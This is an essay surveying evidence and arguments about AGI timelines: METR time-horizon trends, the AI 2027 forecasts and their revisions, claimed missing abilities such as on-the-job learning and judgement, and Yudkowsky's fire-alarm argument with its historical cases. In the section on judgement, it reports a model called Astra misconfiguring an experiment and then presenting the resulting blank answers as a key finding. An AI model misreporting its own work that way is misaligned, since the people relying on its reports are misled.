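Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. In the 50-step example, the length of task a model can finish half the time grows from about 7 steps to about 69 when accuracy per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99. Halving the error rate roughly doubles this length, so a steady fall in errors can produce an exponential rise in the horizon.

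GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours at the start of 2026 and Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours soon afterwards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. He had thought progress could be much faster that year, but even the big increases in training produced no very large jumps.

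This is the strongest evidence for Christiano's side, because anyone following the trend had notice that longer tasks were coming. The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities.

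ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of time are equal steps in difficulty. Across 228 tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

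The tasks are also tidier than most work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that take two to four hours, which implies a horizon far below a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the same models' horizons at 80% success. His estimates of METR's horizon were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon at Google.

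Naam inferred METR's figures from an index of other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are unreliable. His method put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours in September, while Todd wrote in October that the measured value looked on track for about six hours by the end of the year. Correcting for this would shrink the gap considerably but not close it. METR found a similar weakness when it added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The trend gives good notice of progress on tasks that a program can check, but rather little notice of progress on other tasks.

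### From a list of gaps to a date

Someone who thinks AI's limitations put AGI far away can estimate when it will arrive by listing the gaps, predicting how long each will take to close, and combining the times. How the times are combined matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose three gaps remain, say in memory, judgement and reliability, and each is equally likely to take one year or four to close.

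If researchers have to close the three gaps one after another, the average wait is 7.5 years. If they can work on all three at once and the times are unrelated, the wait is however long the slowest gap takes, which averages about 3.6 years. If a single discovery would close all three, the average wait is 2.5 years, with a 50% chance of finishing in one year. The limitations and the estimates for each gap are the same in all three cases.

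The list may also be incomplete. In late 2024, Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* compared AI to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics and swimming, but has never tried a sport with an opponent or teammates. Nobody would know how badly it played tennis until it was good enough to compete. The essay concluded that AGI was not near, despite very fast progress. One reader objected that several of its examples, such as fixing an underperforming team, were hard for AI mainly because it had no access to the relevant emails.

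*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came with a forecast of this kind. It estimated when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the work of the best AI company's engineers faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic first estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tests. They then added time for what the tests left out, including longer projects, large codebases and work without ready feedback, and for gaps they hadn't thought of. A computer picked a value for each at random from a range, added them up and repeated this many times to give a spread of dates. The results centred on 2027 and 2028.

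The sharpest criticism, from a physicist who blogs as titotal, concerned the growth of the time horizon. In one version of the forecast, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6, and infinitely many take 40 months in total. An AI that starts with a one-hour horizon would reach a work year in 27 months and a hundred work years in 34, compared with 44 and 70 months if every doubling took 4 months. The curve therefore produces an early date almost regardless of where AI stands now or how long a task it must handle.

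Progress may accelerate somewhat, since a person who can manage a one-year project has most of the skills for a two-year one. Doubling times have shortened. But in August 2025, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the accelerating curve required four hours by the end of that year. By Todd's account, AI reached three hours in April 2026, so the curve was months too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

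By then the team had a new model, and Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. The term means an AI so useful for writing code that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the date to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements, and part came from Kokotajlo lowering the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

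In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

Three months later they revised again, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, and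 they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Several methods gave dates in 2027 or 2028, but they aren't independent, since the METR report was the biggest influence on the revision. The report covers one company, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the conclusion consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. Still, the team publishes its assumptions, so a critic can reject one and work out how far the date would move, which isn't possible with no more than the claim that AGI is decades away because AI lacks judgement.

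### How forecasters did

When Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, nearly every group had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception, and were only slightly too optimistic. You would have done fairly well by assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen.

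The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium problems. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years later. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

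He traces his other misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read scores too literally. On a steady exponential path, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks like almost nothing. People who dismiss very low scores make a similar mistake.

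Cotra, whose long timeline Yudkowsky had attacked, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she forecast that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by December, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. Astra's reported time horizon is one work week, or about 40 hours, which matches her 80th percentile.

Some forecasts were too slow, but Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found the median answers mostly close. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath and 60% on a test of simple computer use, and the actual scores were 40.7% and 72.6%. The clear miss was a set of hacking challenges, where AI scored 20 points higher than the median forecast. Respondents were looking only a year ahead, which is easier than predicting when AI will master mathematics.

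Optimists look worse in AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had resolved by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold came true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five prominent predictions are a poor sample, but the failures were mostly about AI replacing or surpassing people, while Todd's list has more predictions about benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters in his review correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

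Many people were also overconfident, whether their forecasts were high or low. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027. On a question about competitive programming, readers could have answered "between 0 and 100%", but Carlini found their ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the correct answer.

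## Arguments that one missing ability puts AGI far away

A trend in test scores can't show that AI lacks an ability if none of the tests measure it. Some well-informed people think current AI lacks such an ability, and that AGI won't arrive until somebody develops it. This is a better argument than pointing to a failed test, because the people who make it usually give a reason why the missing ability should take a long time to develop.

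### Learning on the job

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote that trying to get language models to help produce his show had made him expect AGI later. After more than a hundred hours of trying, he rated the models "5/10" at jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He found this impressive, but the models didn't improve from there, while his human editors had become very good by noticing what worked and remembering it.

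AI companies generally stop changing a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, before they release it. The model can still pick up a user's preferences during a conversation. Patel found that a model's suggestions for an essay improved after he rewrote a few paragraphs himself, but the improvement was gone by the next session. Written notes help a little. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student a description of what went wrong.

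An AI that forgot the job every night couldn't replace most employees, so any definition of AGI based on work probably requires this ability. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into existing models, and noted that even ideas that look simple in hindsight had taken years to work out. That October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an interview quoted on Willison's blog that an agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire. He said no agent yet was, and he expected getting there to take about a decade.

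Two of the replies on the Dwarkesh Podcast site disputed the premise about time. Greenblatt thought the gap was one of degree. He argued that people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a good result, does the same thing less efficiently. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. An *AI 2027* co-author agreed with nearly all of the essay but gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2028, arguing that once AI could do the programming in AI research, the research would speed up, and a discovery expected in 2032 would come years sooner.

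In an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI companies were paying for simulated environments where models could practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn such things by themselves, and that AGI wasn't imminent if they wouldn't. But the training could be useful even if models will soon learn by themselves, because practising on enough different programs might be how they learn to pick up new ones.

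By November 2026 Patel expected AGI sooner than he had before, though he still thought models couldn't learn on the job. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Yet Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He changed his forecast mostly because of mathematics, where models had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. He thinks AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models are good at, because it has numbers to improve, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. An AI could improve those numbers without remembering Patel's taste in clips, and along the way it might find a method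 for learning on the job. The *AI 2027* author had made much the same argument to him in 2025.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objected that finding a good measure is most of the work, because an AI will score higher on a bad one without becoming more capable. Patel replied that advances in AI tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and first got reasoning models working on school mathematics and simple code. But these are famous successes, and techniques that raised only one score are easily forgotten, so the examples don't show how often advances carry over.

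The 2025 essay also gives a reason to expect a long wait, and this one has little to do with learning. The computing power behind the best models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and the supply of chips, electricity and money can't sustain that growth much beyond 2030. After that, progress has to come mainly from new ideas, so Patel expected the chance of AGI in any given year to drop sharply. If he is right, an ability that isn't quite ready by the end of the decade could arrive much later.

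### Learning from little data

People can often learn a new idea from one or two examples, while neural networks may need thousands. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top level of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, learned from 971,000 human games and then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. This gap matters because work is full of new situations, and nobody can supply a thousand examples of each. In 2025 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum relied heavily on the gap to argue that the chance of AGI by 2032 was below one in a thousand.

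Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours. But the teenager has already spent seventeen years looking at the world. By LeCun's estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. A trained model can also learn a new task quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out unfamiliar puzzle games in about as many moves as people need. Part of the gap in learning speed therefore comes from comparing an untrained machine with a person who has years of experience.

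Greenblatt's reply is more damaging, because he doubts that AGI needs to learn as efficiently as people do. He estimates that a brain performs around 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected companies to soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, which is over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. If AI matched the best people in how much it learned from a given amount of data and computation, runs of that size would immediately produce something vastly superhuman. He therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it matches people at learning from little data. If he is right, human-level efficiency is a very late milestone, and its absence is almost no evidence that AGI is far away.

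The forum argument got an informal test in mathematics. In October 2025 a commenter told the writer that AI could make up in speed and cost what it lacked in efficiency, for example by reading every paper and combining the results into new proofs. The writer thought mathematicians were just using the models as search engines, but agreed that a model that produced new proofs this way would have had a novel idea. The commenter was willing to bet that this would happen within two years, and it happened in about one. Patel describes hundreds of important results from OpenAI, and a Millennium Prize problem that took 88 hours. The models produced these results even though they still needed far more data than any mathematician.

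The figure of one in a thousand depends on assuming that six unsolved research problems are independent. The same writer listed these problems, which include data efficiency, continual learning and reliability, and thought AGI needed solutions to all of them. If each had a 32% chance of being solved by 2032, independently of the others, the chance of solving all six would be about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 5% chance that they are really the same problem, as translation and Winograd schemas largely turned out to be, so that one discovery with a 32% chance would solve them all. The chance of solving all six then rises to about 1.7%, sixteen times as much.

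### Situations unlike the training data

In the 1990s Gary Marcus trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, such as 1111, they tended to answer 1110. A person shown the same examples would probably guess that the rule was "copy the number", but the part of the network that produced the last digit had only been trained to produce a 0. Marcus has argued ever since that neural networks do well on cases between their training examples and badly on cases outside them, and that making them bigger widens the range of cases they can handle but doesn't fix the weakness.

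LeCun reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks predicting text can't teach systems enough about the physical world, and that they should learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of their actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems of this kind. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called the problem very fundamental.

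AGI would certainly need to cope with surprises, since they are common in ordinary work. The reason to expect slow progress is that a long tail of rare situations delayed driverless cars.

It is hard to tell, though, whether a task is really unlike a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, although their designers had tried to make them unlike anything a model had seen. A sceptic can answer that the games must have resembled something in the data, and outsiders can't check, because the companies don't publish what they train on. No result could count against the theory if every failure is taken to show that a task was outside the data and every success that it was inside. Open problems in mathematics are a fairer test, because there were no existing answers to train on. Models passed that test, but they had practised mathematics an enormous amount. So "unlike the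 training data" is a matter of degree, and anyone making the argument needs to say how unlike the data a situation has to be before models fail.

Even if Marcus and LeCun are right about the weakness, neither has shown that fixing it will take a long time. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbolic methods, such as logic and computer programs, and in 2025 he said that models that write and run code had vindicated him. He may well be right, but in that case companies are already adding what he says is missing. LeCun said the same year that he expected his own approach to work on a small scale within three to five years.

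### Physical skill

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox: it is comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests like an adult, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve these abilities, so seeing and moving feel effortless and we underestimate how hard they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people are rather bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat us.

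Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines and the reverse, may be weaker than many people think. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has objected that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both. If you leave those out, the remaining tasks will seem to fit the pattern.

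In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Rodney Brooks criticizes companies that hoped to teach humanoid robots household chores by training them on videos of people's hands. He objects that video leaves out touch. A human hand has around 17,000 touch sensors of the relevant kind, and he describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though she could see what she was doing. He thinks speech and image recognition advanced quickly partly because engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and pictures well. Nobody has done the same for touch, so he expects dexterity to take much longer than the companies have promised.

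That is a good reason to expect slow progress, since a better language model won't by itself supply the missing recordings. Robots could collect their own, but only in real time and with hands that wear out. Most definitions of AGI don't require manual skill, so slow progress here doesn't show that AGI is far away under those definitions. The strict definition in surveys of AI researchers does require it, since it includes surgery and plumbing.

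Someone who expects full automation to take a long time can still see a substantial chance of superhuman AI much sooner. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives the forecaster Ege Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Yet Erdil puts about a 20% chance on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, producing systems better than any human expert before 2029. He also expects AI to be controlling robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. If that happens, AI will have managed another chore that looked hard, though folding laundry is much easier than plumbing.

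### Judgement in open-ended work

The best direct evidence that models lack judgement comes from Epoch AI, which tested them on its own work. In the November round, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and neither produced anything that met the standard for an employee. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre at the level Epoch expects from a contractor. Hong found that, on research tasks, models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

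For example, in the October round, Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. A human assistant might make that mistake too. But Hong and colleagues describe how Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models, when it should have checked the setup after seeing so many blanks.

Any definition of AGI based on the work it can do requires judgement about which research questions are important. This judgement should be slow to develop, because training works best when a program can check the answer, and nobody has a program that can check whether a research question is important.

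In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) nevertheless found that a model chose experiments better than experts did. They gave models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each problem.

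Efficiency was measured by how much computing time a model needed to match a given result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Among the leading models, efficiency had been doubling every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results had been doubling only about every fifteen months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mostly improved by reaching good answers much sooner, rather than by finding much better ones.

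The two tests can be reconciled, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and a quick, reliable score, which open-ended work lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. The figure of 0.54 also probably understates the model's efficiency, because the experts it was compared with could see their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure how much the result varied from one run to the next, a weakness that resembles Astra's mistake at Epoch. The best human experts measured this variation first and then ignored improvements smaller than it.

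They also had a model sort 540 of the final submissions by how new their methods were, and none contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. The experts' submissions contained no new components either. Most people on these problems combined known methods, as the better models did. Patel thinks much of AI research is like this, citing the transformer, whose main ingredient was already in use before 2017. If he's right, AI could speed up AI research a great deal without inventing anything, though it may eventually run out of things to combine.

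Models look weaker at choosing which problem to work on, which TasteVal doesn't test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This kind of scoring rewards predicting what other people will do, so a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a failure, though such proposals seem unlikely to explain most of the misses.

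None of this shows that judgement will take long. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, nearly double what the Center for AI Safety measured for Opus 4.8. That is still low for something supposed to replace workers, and the remaining tasks may be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the work.

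### Byrnes on the brain's learning method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with the sceptics about the limits of language models but thinks the danger could still be close. He thinks the human brain has a powerful and fairly simple way of learning that language models lack. They get most of their ability by imitating what people have written, whereas people started without any books and, over thousands of years, invented language, farming and science. Byrnes doubts that language models could do the same without human writing to learn from, so he doesn't expect them to become AGI just by getting bigger. But somebody could discover the brain's method at any time, and he sees no reason why this would need a huge company or more computing power than we already have. In essays from 2025 he guessed that, once a system of the new kind did anything impressive, reaching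 superintelligence might take no more than thirty person-years of further research, which a small team could do in a year or two. On this view, a list of things language models can't do offers very little reassurance, because the danger would come from a different kind of system, which may not exist yet.

Christiano's argument for gradual progress is the natural objection, since it implies that the public would see mediocre versions of the new method first. Byrnes can answer that mediocre versions come first only when they are worth selling, and that an incomplete learning method may be worth nothing. Evidence from today's models seems unlikely to settle this, which is a problem for Byrnes as well as his critics.

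### Slow adoption

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, but not because it lacks some ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took around forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it, not just replace steam engines with motors. Hospitals and banks will be slow to adopt AI because mistakes there can do serious harm.

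This argument is about when AI will transform most people's work, not when AI will be able to do that work, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI next year. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't regard AGI as a useful milestone. Patel disagreed with part of the argument in 2025, arguing on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that big companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because the companies were stodgy.

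The date of AGI can depend on how quickly the AI industry itself adopts AI, but not on how quickly other industries, such as healthcare, do. The AI industry has adopted it quickly. Patel cites OpenAI's report that the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to over $7,000 in a single summer. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. Both companies have an interest in reporting high figures, and neither figure shows how much faster the research went as a result.

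### Which premise each argument relies on

Each argument needs all three premises, but relies on one of them more than the others.

| Missing ability | Is the failure real? | Does AGI need it? | Will it take long? | Relies most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job | Yes, from one session to the next | For most jobs, but perhaps not for AI research | Patel thought so in 2025 but now expects it by 2030 | Time |
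| Learning from little data | Yes in training, much less within a session | Probably not at the human level | Unclear | Need |
| Unfamiliar situations | Sometimes, but outsiders can't tell what is unfamiliar | Yes | It did for driving, but not for puzzle games | A real failure |
| Physical skill | Yes | Only if AGI includes physical work | Probably | Need |
| Judgement | Yes | Yes | Unclear, though some parts are improving fast | Time |

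Of the five, judgement is the strongest reason to think AGI isn't here. To argue from it that AGI is far away, someone would have to show that judgement improves slowly, which repeated rounds of a test like Epoch's could do. In the two rounds so far, the best Claude model scored 65% in October and 82% in November, while OpenAI's best stayed at 65%.

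## Yudkowsky's argument that no fire alarm will sound

In October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that it was a mistake to wait for a clearer sign that AGI is near, because no sign would ever be clear enough. Someone who can't tell how long AI will take to acquire judgement, or to learn on the job, may decide to wait for such a sign. Yudkowsky wrote mainly for people who thought AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on making it safe.

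By "fire alarm" Yudkowsky meant a signal that lets everyone leave without embarrassment, even if it isn't strong evidence of a fire. He couldn't remember leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire, and he thought smoke coming from under a door was better evidence. But a 1968 experiment found that people in a smoky room often look at one another and stay in their seats. He thought they did this because nobody wants to seem frightened.

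His argument comes down to four premises and two conclusions:

1. Until AGI exists, people will be able to explain away every sign that it is near.
2. A sign that people can explain away won't make it common knowledge that acting is acceptable.

From these he concludes that nothing short of a working AGI will be a fire alarm.

3. People who plan to start work on safety when AGI is closer are, in effect, waiting for a fire alarm.
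4. The work takes a long time, and some of it could start now.

He concludes that these people will start too late to help much, or never start at all.

Yudkowsky's argument allows for plenty of smoke, meaning signs that AGI may be approaching. He thought AlphaGo might have been one such sign, and he expected more. He did not claim that AGI was near. He thought it was hard to guess how many discoveries were still missing, and that the best forecasters of earlier inventions were probably the ones who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades", whether the invention was a day or decades away.

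He also set a very high standard for an alarm, which has to be an "unmistakable sign" that everyone knows about and agrees on. Few dangers have produced one, so the first conclusion could easily be true even if most of his reasons for it were wrong. The second conclusion matters more and is harder to defend, because it holds only if a sign that persuades many people, but not everyone, won't be enough to get the work done.

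### Wright, Fermi and Rutherford

Yudkowsky supports the first premise partly with history. He writes that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people who will build them.

His first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother Orville in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. The evidence is a speech Wilbur gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, points out that he may have misremembered the remark, made it up to improve the story, or said it in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. Frustration seems the most likely explanation, because the brothers had just had a bad season at Kitty Hawk, where their glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur probably did say something of the kind, but he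 didn't act as if he believed it. He had written to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 that he was convinced human flight was possible, and by the end of 1901 he and Orville were testing wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel.

Newspapers are better evidence of what people expected. On 9 October 1903 *The New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wrights flew ten weeks later. But the editorial was mocking the failure of Samuel Langley's aircraft, which the US War Department had funded with $50,000, so some officials must have thought flight was fairly close. Informed people disagreed until the Wrights flew, which fits Yudkowsky's premise. In hindsight, one good sign was that engines were becoming about as powerful for their weight as bird muscle. Someone who tracked that ratio could have made a good forecast, if they had known to track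 it.

Yudkowsky also writes that in 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. The figure comes from the physicist Leo Szilard's recollections of a conversation in which Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it".

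Turning a 10% chance of success into 90% confidence in failure is correct arithmetic, but it makes Fermi sound more dismissive than he was. Events that a good forecaster considers 10% likely should happen one time in ten, so Aird suggests that Fermi's only mistake may have been to call such a chance remote. A commenter replied that the exact number hardly matters, because less than four years before the reactor ran, even Fermi lacked most of the information he needed. That seems right, but Fermi didn't wait for someone else to provide it. Within weeks he was running experiments at Columbia University to find out whether fission released enough neutrons. (Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, if possible at all, but admits that he didn't keep the source.)

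Rutherford is the weakest of the three examples. In September 1933 he called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and Yudkowsky compares him to AI researchers who judge the future by how hard their own work is. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing particles at them. Nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released, and Rutherford was right about that method. Nobody discovered fission, which made nuclear power possible, until December 1938.

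Rutherford's dismissive remark annoyed Szilard into thinking of the chain reaction, perhaps the next day, though historians dispute the date and how much of the idea he had worked out. Szilard then spent years failing to find an element that would sustain one. Aird thought Rutherford's error was less surprising given that his remark had prompted the idea. A commenter replied that this made forecasting seem even harder, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery, and Aird largely conceded the point.

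The Rutherford case does show how fast the outlook can change. In 1933 a sensible physicist could have thought nuclear power was decades away, and nine years later Fermi's reactor was running. But physicists took fission seriously once they knew about it, publishing about a hundred papers on it within a year.

### Whether these cases are typical

Aird notes that searching history for embarrassing forecasts will turn up a few whether experts are wrong 1% or 99% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that even hand-picked cases set a minimum for how often such surprises happen. If there have been 100 important technologies, and flight and nuclear weapons both surprised almost the whole world, the next one has at least about a 2% chance of doing the same. That could be enough to justify preparing for something as dangerous as AGI might be, but it is far from "very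 often".

Many technologies have stayed decades away. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but fusion still doesn't supply anyone's electricity. In the 1990s nanotechnology enthusiasts expected machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and Yudkowsky once expected them by 2010.

These cases don't refute Yudkowsky, because he grants that the people who said "decades" were often right. He claims that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same fifty years before an invention as two years before it. If that were exactly true, an expert's pessimism would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and we could ignore it, but it probably isn't. Suppose experts are pessimistic 95% of the time when a technology is far away and 50% of the time when it is two years away. Someone who started with even odds between the two should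 then put about 66% on the distant date after hearing from a pessimistic expert. I made up these frequencies, and three surprising cases aren't enough to estimate the real ones.

A list published in advance is a fairer sample. Muehlhauser (2016) looked at one from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had judges score the list, and they found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications had come true, but fewer than half of the others had. When Kahn and Wiener were wrong, they had usually expected too much, though they made this mistake least often in the field closest to AI. Todd found that when recent forecasts about AI itself were wrong, they mostly expected too little.

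Evans, in *Not even wrong*, describes two equal and opposite fallacies. One is to laugh at a technology, and the other is to defend it by pointing out that people laughed at earlier successes. Neither predicts whether the technology will work. To forecast that, you need a theory of why this particular technology will or won't improve.

### What researchers can see from where they stand

Yudkowsky's next reason is that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasts come from people who know less. By the autumn of 1942 Fermi could see that his reactor would work, but most physicists couldn't. Even Harry Truman didn't learn of the bomb project during his short time as vice-president.

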